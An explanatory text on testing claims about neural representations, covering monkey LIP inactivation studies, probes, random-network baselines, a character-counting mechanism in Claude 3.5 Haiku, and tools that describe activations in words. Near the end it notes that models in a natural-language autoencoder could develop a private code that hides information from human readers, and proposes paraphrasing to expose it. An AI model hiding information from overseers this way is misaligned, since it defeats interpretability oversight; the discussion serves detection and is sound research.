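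Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision signals don't appear to be critical for judging motion. The signals might be feedback from areas that have already made the decision, or a product of the monkeys' long training.

### Whether other areas take over

Another possibility is that LIP normally contributes to the decision and other areas take over when it is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no gradual recovery within or across sessions. They also placed both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP covered, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and performance still didn't clearly change.

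In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that earlier injections had missed many of the relevant neurons. They mapped these neurons, which covered 6 to 10 millimetres of cortex in one direction and 3 to 7 in the other, and then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two lights had appeared first.

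In the first 100 trials after the first injection, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial effect, the monkeys were right on about 60% of trials when that target was correct and 80% to 100% when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Two monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of a session, so they had adapted to the task without recovering in general.

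This shows that a lack of effect over a whole session can hide a large effect at the start, but not that LIP adds up evidence about motion. The consistent effect was a preference for one side, much like the one Katz and colleagues had seen with remembered targets, while the effects on sensitivity differed from monkey to monkey. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both choices, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias. That is plausible, but we would also expect a bias if LIP only helped to select where to look.

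Even an area with a well-established role can seem unnecessary once the effect of suppressing it fades. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) found that suppressing MT neurons biased judgements of motion only briefly. Jeurissen and colleagues attribute this to compensation within a single trial.

Pohl and colleagues, however, count LIP as functional because stimulating it changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. Katz and colleagues point out that electrical current can also activate areas connected to LIP, so the effect may have arisen elsewhere.

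### A simple feature and an equally important complex one

Researchers who train an artificial network can choose which features its task requires. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. For each list, a network had to report an easy feature, the value of a particular entry, and a hard one, whether four other entries added up to an odd number, which no weighted sum of the entries can reveal. After training, the networks reported both features perfectly for new lists.

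The experimenters then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each feature explained:

R² = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activation from the feature) / (total variation)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's representations, and the hard one only about 5%. The network needed both features equally, since each determined one of its two answers.

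Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network's activations along each feature's direction, which is the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and absent. Changes along the easy feature's direction could reverse the easy answer for every list without affecting the hard answer. Changes along the hard feature's direction could reverse the hard answer without affecting the easy answer, although extremely large changes affected the easy answer too.

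A layer with two numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then accounts for nine times as much variance. If the next layer gives the second number three times the weight of the first, both features influence the output equally. But pairs of numbers that differ only in the easy feature are 6 units apart, while pairs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 units apart. A table of these distances would show two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature.

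This affects several common methods. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which a network's activity varied most, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance until they kept at least four directions. The distance table of a network trained on both features was similar to that of a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from that of a network trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. Two systems can therefore have similar tables because they share a few simple features, even if everything more complex that they compute differs.

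The gap has at least two causes. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations, so the feature's final value explains only part of the activity involved in computing it. Training the hard feature first and counting all activity related to its four entries eliminated the gap.

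Networks often represent simpler features more strongly, but some image networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour first. Nobody knows whether brains have a similar bias toward simpler features. If they do, a model could predict most of the activity in a brain area and still miss the most complex things the area computes.

### The same output from different arrangements

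Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has to arrange its activations without changing its output. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, for which they could describe every solution to a task exactly. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement. For example, they found one in which the activations for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

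They did something similar with a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, yet it still classified every training image as before. Conversely, two networks with identical activations can produce different outputs if their later weights differ.

Something must therefore explain why trained networks so often have orderly activations. Good performance on new data doesn't require them in the linear networks, and neither does resistance to noise in the input. Resistance to noise in the weights does. Suppose a feature with value 1 passes through a weight w₁ into the hidden layer and a weight w₂ out of it, and the output should also be 1, so w₁w₂ = 1. If each weight has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

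σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

With weight noise of σ = 0.1, the error is 0.0201 for weights of 1 and 1. For weights of 4 and 0.25, which give the same output without noise, the error is 0.1607, about eight times as large. A network could scale one feature in its hidden layer to four times the size of another, but noise in its weights would then cause a larger error in its output. In the linear networks, the solutions least affected by such noise all have the same table of similarities, which reflects the task.

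Similar structure in two systems may thus come from a shared need for robustness, which fits the finding that separately trained simple networks had matching distances only when training penalised large weights. A network can also move from one solution to another while its output stays exactly the same. A decoder fitted to its old activations will then fail, much as one does when neurons' responses drift.

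### Computing on encrypted data

The most extreme case Lampinen and colleagues consider is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. A very limited version encrypts each bit by adding a secret key bit and writing 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even. If both key bits are 1, the bits 1 and 0 become 0 and 1.

A machine without the keys can compute, in encrypted form, whether the original bits differ. It applies the same rule to the encrypted bits and gets 0 + 1 = 1. Someone with the keys adds the keys by the same rule, which gives 0 because 1 + 1 is even, and then adds this to the machine's answer. The result is 1, which correctly indicates that the original bits differ. Full versions of the technique can also multiply, which is enough for any algebraic calculation, and each intermediate result stays encrypted.

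If the keys are random, an encrypted bit in this example carries no information about the original bit without the key, so no decoder could recover the original from it. But flipping the encrypted bit would always reverse the final answer, so an intervention would show that the machine depends on the encrypted bit. A decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't using a feature. Anyone who thinks the machine represents the original data also has a reason not to require that representations be linearly decodable.

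Real brains and networks probably don't use representations nearly as hard to read as homomorphically encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may bias learning systems towards simpler formats.

### Features found in untrained networks

A decoder can also succeed at reading out information that the system has not learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect one form of this problem. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have label 7. Because the labels are random, a language model would not have learned them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its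 accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 93%, most of its success could come from memorising.

Their test changed which layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, seemed better. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

A control task shows what a probe can learn by itself. To find out what training has added to a network, researchers can run the same analysis on a network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should do this routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related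 to the task.

The cause was the number of tests. If a scan has 10,000 voxels and the analysis accepts any result that had less than a 0.001 probability of arising by chance, about 10 voxels will pass even if there is no real effect. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by the number of voxels, which gives 0.000005, keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose parameters were random, so it had learned nothing about language. Its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still contained many patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. The harder cases are effects that clearly exceed chance but are no larger in a trained network than in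 a random one.

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn from them that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about what the word means.

Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few components, have the same difficulty. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and colleagues, compared components from trained and random language models. In the usual procedure, another language model describes what activates each component, and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the component is active. Components from random models often scored about as well as those from trained ones. A component that responds to one word is easy to describe, even if nothing in the model uses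 it.

Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love found similarly misleading evidence when testing ideas about the hippocampus. They showed object-recognition networks views from different positions in a simulated room. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, and others resembled cells that respond to borders or head direction. Untrained networks had such units too. With these units removed, a decoder could still recover the position from the others.

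The view of a room changes as one moves through it, so many units in any complicated network that receives the view will respond more in some places than in others. Place-like responses alone are therefore not enough to infer a navigation system. Rats and mice may still use their place cells. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate place cells that normally fire near a reward, and the mice tended to behave as if they had reached the reward.

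The random-network baseline can also mislead in the opposite direction. A linear probe could recover Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A researcher who required the probe to do much better on the trained network would have rejected the feature, although the later intervention showed that the network relied on it. The comparison measures how much training has improved the format of the information, but it doesn't show whether the trained network uses information that was available from the start.

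### What interventions miss

Interventions avoid this problem but can produce false results of their own. A strong change to one signal can put a network into a state that no input produces. It can also hide the effects of other signals, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so an experimenter might conclude that a network has one mechanism for a task when it has several.

Researchers have to find a signal before they can intervene on it. If they look for the directions in which activity varies most, they will test the easy feature and may miss the hard one.

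Removing a signal can fail for the same reason that silencing LIP may have failed. Suppose two numbers in a network, a and b, are both 1 when a sentence has a plural subject and both 0 when it has a singular one. The network chooses a plural verb if either is 1.

| Change to a plural sentence | a | b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | plural |
| Remove a | 0 | 1 | plural |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | plural |
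| Remove both | 0 | 0 | singular |

Suppose either of two numbers inside a network is enough to produce its output. Removing one alone has no effect, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network used neither. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a major reason why causal methods produce conflicting explanations. In some language models, removing one component leaves the behaviour unchanged because others compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

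The table also fits the network from the earlier patching example. That network normally reads only b, but its leftover unit produces a plural verb when a is 1 and b is 0. Switching the numbers on and off therefore can't distinguish it from a network with a backup, so the experimenter has to look at ordinary inputs. If b sometimes fails on long or unusual sentences and a then keeps the verb plural, a is a working backup. If a and b never differ on any real sentence, the network's response to a alone is an accident of its wiring.

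In brain experiments, silencing one area can also disturb another that depends on it, so a loss of performance needn't mean that the task relies on processing in the silenced area itself. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that neither a positive nor a negative result from silencing an area is conclusive by itself.

### How to settle the dispute about LIP

A better experiment would compare how a monkey's choices change when LIP activity varies naturally with how they change when an experimenter sets it. Suppose that, for the same weak motion, the monkey chooses the left target on 35% of trials when the LIP activity favouring that target is low and on 65% when the activity is high. The experimenter then raises the activity from the low level to the high one, using a pattern of firing that also occurs naturally.

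| Leftward choices after the change | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Still 35% | The activity reflects the decision, or both have a common cause |
| 65% | The activity influences the decision, by enough to explain the natural relation |
| 95% | The intervention did more than the natural signal does, perhaps by activating other areas |

A result between 35% and 65% would suggest that the activity influences the decision but that something else contributes to the natural relation between the two. Present methods can't control LIP this precisely, but even a rough version of the experiment would be more informative than testing only whether stimulation has any effect.

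Recordings could help to find the source of the natural relation between LIP activity and choices. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measured how well local voltages in visual areas MT and V4 predicted monkeys' choices, before and after silencing the neurons' spikes. If the same were done in LIP and a choice signal survived, it would have to come at least partly from elsewhere.

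The experimenter would also need to silence all of LIP quickly and analyse the first trials separately. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres would remove the monkeys' main reason to favour one side, so a loss of evidence should appear as lower sensitivity to motion. To test whether another area can take over, the experimenter could silence the frontal eye field, which has similar decision signals, both alone and together with LIP. The monkeys should also do a task with the same eye movements but no motion to judge.

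If sensitivity to motion fell from the first trial and the other task was unaffected, LIP would very probably be using motion evidence to make the decision. If both tasks suffered equally, LIP would more likely be helping to choose or remember where to look. If sensitivity fell only when the frontal eye field was also silent, both sides would be partly right, because LIP would contribute to the decision without being necessary for it.

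## Testing a claim about a language model's activations

Experimenters can't yet set the activity of LIP to a chosen natural level, but they can do nearly that in a language model, and then repeat the same trial exactly. One claim about a language model has had many such tests. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, represents how many characters the current line of text contains. (The paper first appeared online in October 2025.)

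### How the model predicts a line break

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too, although its input is a list of token numbers that doesn't include the tokens' lengths. Suppose lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

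Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. They averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay in order along a winding curve, a little like a stretched spring.

The first clue had come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can break up activations from several layers at once. Ten of its components responded to the character count. Each is active over one stretch of the line, such as characters 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The stretches overlap, much as the place fields of place cells do along a track, so about two components are active at most counts. The stretches are wider later in the line, so the components indicate the count less precisely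 at character 120 than at character 20.

A mix of two or three neighbouring components closely approximates any point on the curve, so the components and the curve are two descriptions of the same activity. Williams and colleagues argue that a network needn't have one correct division into parts, because the best division depends on what a researcher wants to explain. The curve better explains how the model compares the count with the width.

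*Attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, make this comparison. A head applies one linear map to the activation at the current position and another to the activations at earlier positions, then takes the most information from the earlier position whose mapped activation best matches the current one. The activation at each line break encodes the length of the line that just ended, along a second curve similar to the first.

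A circle gives a simplified version. Let a count c lie at an angle of 2c degrees and a width w at 2w degrees, and let a head turn the count forward by 16 degrees before comparing them. The match is then

match = cos(2w − 2c − 16°)

which is highest when w − c = 8, whatever the width. The head therefore responds most strongly when eight characters remain. If the model stored both numbers as sizes along a straight line, the head could only multiply them. A count of 20 on a 150-character line would give 3,000, more than the 2,500 of a full 50-character line, so no threshold would mark the end of every line.

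Haiku's attention heads turn the real curve in this way. Before the turn, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A single head responds similarly when 5 and 17 characters remain, so the model adds the outputs of several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, and a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. A flat boundary in this space separated real line breaks from other tokens with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

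### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that a response removes, and it is high for the character count. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A second kind of probe, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5 characters.

If all 150 counts are equally common, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 150 = 7.23 bits. An error of 5 characters leaves at most about log₂(5√(2πe)) = 4.37 bits. The activation therefore provides at least 2.86 bits, for a sensitivity of at least 2.86/7.23 = 0.40. The true value is presumably close to 1, since the prompt fixes the count and different prompts almost never share an activation. The lower figure is more informative about the model because it describes what a simple reader can extract. An error of 5 characters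 is too large to tell whether "aluminum" fits, but later layers encode the count more precisely.

Gurnee and colleagues did not measure specificity, the share of a response's variability that the feature accounts for. Specificity must be tiny for the whole activation, which also carries information about the rest of the prompt. It makes more sense to measure it for the six-dimensional part of the activation that contains the curve. The 95% figure is not that measurement, because it describes averages over many texts, and averaging removes the variability that a measure of specificity should include.

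Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came closer to measuring it in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where they found a similar curve. They fitted an ideal helix to the activations of individual tokens, and it explained 69% of the variance in the three directions they examined. The rest of the variance could come from noise, traces of particular words, or the curve not being quite a helix.

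### Other words and other tasks

For this claim, the words on the line are nuisance variables. A response to the 42nd character should be the same whatever the line is about, and whether it has six long words or ten short ones.

The way Haiku counts gives some reason for doubt, because its first layer estimates the number of characters rather than adding them up exactly. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the previous line break, which favours a low count. After that, it contributes a default estimate of about 40 characters (eight tokens of about five characters each), adjusted for the length of recent tokens. Several heads with different ranges together improve the estimate, but a line of unusual tokens could still shift it.

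Some components also depend on the line's width. Of three that respond between about 20 and 45 characters into a line, one responds at every width, one responds more strongly in wide lines, and one responds more strongly when the line is about to end.

Gurnee and colleagues found a failure of invariance when they inserted the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. In records of changes to code, "@@" is a marker, and it can make sense to start counting a line's length after it. It should make no difference in ordinary prose, but attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer favoured a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly resembled code or punctuation between items.

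The same trick worked when the model was asked which of two lines was shorter, and its answer depended on the length of the text after the "@@". This looks like a specific miscount, which is the kind of evidence asked for by people who think a representation must be able to be wrong.

Computing the invariance score would require a further experiment, which Gurnee and colleagues do not report. A researcher would collect tokens that all fall at character 42 and measure how much of the remaining variation along the six directions is explained by the word lengths, the width and the type of text. A useful second check, also not reported, would be to fit a probe to English prose and test it on code or German.

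Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used random strings instead of words, so vocabulary can't explain their result. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with two random strings of equal length and then a third of the same kind, and looked for where the model predicted the third would end. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length.

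They also compared how the model stores a target length in random strings, in DNA sequences and in requests for a sentence with a set number of words. The patterns matched across tasks after rescaling, so the same pattern seems to stand for different numbers of characters, words or DNA letters depending on the task. "Target length in the units of the task" would describe these activations better than "number of characters". This comparison doesn't settle whether the same is true of the count in Haiku.

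### Order along the curve

On the structural view, relations between character counts should match relations between activations. Nearby counts do have similar activations in Haiku. As the difference between counts grows, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again, because the curve the activations lie on bends back towards itself. The activations preserve which counts are neighbours, but the straight-line distance between them doesn't rise steadily with the difference in characters.

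T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. In the two directions of greatest variation, the average activation turned 1.94° per character in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.90° in Qwen3-8B, 1.76° in Gemma-2-9B and 1.82° in GPT-2.

These figures are weaker evidence of a special shape than they seem. Suppose only that activations become less similar as the counts get further apart. Across the line, the activations then follow roughly half a cosine wave in the direction of greatest variation and roughly a whole one in the next direction. A point that follows both waves turns by 270° in total, or 1.8° for each of the 149 steps between 150 positions. That is almost exactly the figure for GPT-2, which is bad at the task. The amount of turning may therefore show little more than that the averages change smoothly. The models do differ in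 how consistently the averages turn, with 99% of the steps going the same way in Llama and only 58% in GPT-2.

The attention heads provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most curves that wind through a few dimensions can't slide along themselves under a linear map. The curve in Haiku can, so one head can detect "a few more than this count" all along the line. The model preserves and uses this relation between counts.

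### Changing the count

The count in Haiku passes both removal and insertion tests. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that contain the curve from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. The small change elsewhere suggests that later layers use those directions for little besides line breaks. Deleting random directions instead had little effect.

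For the second test, they returned to the aluminum prompt. If a is the activation and μ(c) is the average activation at count c, they replaced a with

a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c)

They did this in three early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. The model's choice between "aluminum" and a line break changed with c, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part. Because the inserted values are averages of real activations, this change is milder than adding an arbitrarily large vector, though the inserted count still contradicts the text. In a similar experiment, they changed the number of characters remaining.

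Todd and colleagues' results complicate this account. Deleting their three directions from Llama also made its line breaks much worse, but deleting three random directions did not. They then trained small additions to the model, rewarding some for correct line breaks and others only for a more perfect helix, regardless of the model's output.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix | Average error in placing a break |
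|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |

Remarkably, training on the helix alone almost halved the error. But the version with the best helix didn't have the best line breaks. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, so the training must also have changed something else.

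The directions for the count matter to the original model, but the precision of the count doesn't seem to limit its performance. The limit may instead be the model's estimate of the line width. The original model did worst when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, with an average error of 32.9 characters, and even a perfect count of the current line is little help without a good estimate of the width.

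### What counts as chance

Deleting random directions provides a chance baseline for the interventions. A randomly chosen head in the same layer provides one for the turning of the curve, and it shows almost no relation between counts and widths. Gurnee and colleagues report no chance baseline for the probe. The obvious choice would be to probe the same model with random parameters.

T-Tech's comparison gives a partial substitute, because some of the models it covers are poor at the task.

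| Model | Best probe score for the count (R²) | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49 | 64–75% (range for its family) |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12–20% (range for its family) |

The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many breaks. Gemma-3-4B predicts breaks well despite a low probe score. Evidently, neither a probe score of 0.7 nor one of 0.5 is enough to tell whether a model can use the count.

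The claim about Haiku is still among the best supported of its kind, mostly because the results of the interventions agree with the mechanism. Its weakest parts are specificity, which no one has measured directly, and invariance, which holds only roughly.

### Maps of places and dates

A character count is a property of text, so the evidence above doesn't show that a language model represents anything other than properties of text. The best-known evidence that it does is Gurnee and Tegmark's recovery of places and dates from Llama 2. They concluded that they had found evidence that such models learn a more coherent picture of the real world, rather than only superficial statistics.

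Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with *static word vectors*. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. For a name with several words, he averaged the vectors. No network processed the names. On Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the scores (R²) were as follows.

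| Source of the numbers | Latitude and longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama 2, as Gurnee and Tegmark reported | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

The probe can use clues that have nothing to do with maps. For instance, the vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for western place names were closer to those for the names of American universities.

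Llama 2 did much better, but Barenholtz found that most of its advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would be enough to score at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between the predicted and real latitudes was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for one set of word vectors.

Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people and places that share a name. These vectors matched Llama-2-7B on year of death but did less well on places, with a median error of 2,448 kilometres compared with 758 for Llama-2-7B.

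This undermines the inference from a good probe score to a map, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 has no map. An error of 758 kilometres is far smaller than one of 2,448, and Barenholtz accepts that he can't tell from his comparison whether the extra accuracy comes from richer word associations or from something else. He also fitted probes on data that left out one continent, then tested them on that continent. For every set of numbers, the probes did worse than guessing the continent's average position. This test is harsh, because a model could arrange the places within each continent correctly and still fail by stretching the gaps between continents.

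Nor does an origin in word statistics make the structure merely verbal. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend their account of the circle of months to years and places. They assume that two words i and j on such a scale occur together with probability

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

where C depends only on the distance d between them on that scale. They show that simple word vectors then vary in waves along the scale, and that a linear probe can recover positions from those waves.

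The circle survives the removal of sentences that mention two months because the time of year affects how often many other words appear, so "January" and "February" still occur with similar words. A defender of the text answer can say that the model has summarised these word counts, to which a defender of the world answer can reply that the time of year produces the pattern in the counts.

### Text or world?

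In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for the text answer with a thought experiment. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages sent through it. The octopus can produce a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and cannot connect the word to the fruit. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

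In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) considers whether preserved structure could supply the missing connection. Like Gładziejewski, he thinks that a match alone isn't enough. The activations might match the world only because they match the statistics of text, which happen to match the world. He also requires that the model be sensitive to the relations among its activations, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the world.

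What counts as success for a model depends on its training. *Pretraining*, the first stage, rewards a model for predicting the next token. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it, a model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still predict text well, but it would be wrong about the capital. Williams argues that the second stage can give a model the task of answering correctly, because the ratings depend on what the answers mean.

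Williams's own example suggests a limit to this argument. Raters who hadn't heard the news would reward "Warsaw" too, so their ratings reflect their beliefs. Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model has written runs, ties success more closely to the facts. Williams also allows that a model could represent the world even if its only task is to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the facts and then depart from them.

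He proposes an experiment to decide between the two answers. A researcher would change a layer's activations to fit the real world better, then change them to fit the word statistics better, and see which change improves the model more. This requires cases where the real world and the word statistics differ. For example, text may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja.

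Williams discusses a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that did part of this. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for cities away from the correct coordinates. The models got much worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. As Williams notes, the study didn't try the rival structure, and it scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

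In another experiment by Todd and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training it only to arrange its activations in ideal circles raised its accuracy to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the answers. But these circles were for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than for the twelve-month calendar, because the model treats June as 6 and adds. The experiment also didn't compare them with circles that fit word statistics better. Copying the improved circles into the original model changed almost nothing, so the result can't show that a better match caused the improvement.

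Invented arrangements of objects avoid some of these difficulties, because no encyclopaedia describes them. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used a made-up dataset to train probes to recover objects' positions from a language model's activations. They then changed the activations to test whether the language model used those positions, and concluded that it has a linear model of space.

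The character count is also evidence against a strict version of the text answer. The token numbers that Haiku receives don't include the width of a printed line, yet training to predict tokens produced an internal estimate of it. A model can therefore represent something that shaped its input but isn't stated in it, when that helps with prediction. Whether it does so for Canberra is a separate question for each model and each fact, and the useful evidence will come from cases where the usual wording contradicts the facts.

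### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what a researcher thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to find the counting mechanism with probes and patching, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the count and the width. A tool that could describe an activation in ordinary language might have helped.

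Researchers can build such a tool by training a language model to answer questions about activations. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. The researcher gives a model a text with known properties, such as an instruction to speak like a pirate, and records its activations. A second copy of the model receives these activations in place of ordinary text, along with a question such as "How will the model speak?" Training adjusts the copy until it gives the right answer, which the researcher knows because they chose the instruction. Anthropic lists a descendant of this method, *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), which trains language models to answer questions about their own activations.

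The other approach needs no questions with known answers. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In a natural-language autoencoder, the compressed version is a piece of text. One model turns an activation h into a description, another sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ, and training reduces the error

‖h − ĥ‖²

If the description leaves out something important about the activation, the second model can't restore it. Anthropic published work on this method in 2026, titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

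Researchers can check both kinds of tool against facts they have planted. They might train a model to hold a secret word that it must never say, record its activations during an unrelated conversation, and see whether the tool can identify the word. The work on activation oracles included tests like this, and the oracles could recover information that a model had learned in extra training and that wasn't in the model's input text.

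The character count would also make a good test. A reliable tool should report about 42 characters at the end of the aluminum prompt, and about 30 after a researcher substitutes the average activation for a count of 30. The words on the line stay the same, so the tool couldn't get the second answer right by working out what the text was.

An activation usually identifies the whole prompt, so a tool that describes activations in words can recover the prompt and then answer from what it learned in its own training. Given an activation from a question about Poland's capital, it might report that the model represents Warsaw even if that model never learned the answer. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that a tool could succeed on several standard tests without access to the model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected facts learned by the describing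 model rather than by the model under study. A fair test therefore needs facts that only one of the two models has learned.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two models in a natural-language autoencoder, one that describes an activation and one that reconstructs it from the description, could settle on a private code in which "a calm sea at dawn" stands for the 42nd character. This recoding would preserve the information needed for an excellent reconstruction, but it would mislead anyone who read the description as ordinary English. Rewording the description before the second model reads it would help expose such a code, since a paraphrase should keep the ordinary meaning but remove the coded information.

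A tool that has always been required to give an answer may give one even when there is nothing to report. Running it on activations from a network with random parameters would provide a chance baseline, because such a network has no plans and any confident description of them must be made up.

Older tools, which label one component at a time, have already produced labels that sound plausible but are wrong. T-Tech compared such labels with the components that track position in a line and found that they often missed the components' role. In Llama-3.1-8B, one component is most active about 62 characters into a line, a pattern that is much easier to see in a graph of activity against position than in a collection of excerpts. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble with dozens of components that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, until they tested them on text of controlled width.

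Even a correct description says only what an activation contains, not whether the model uses it.

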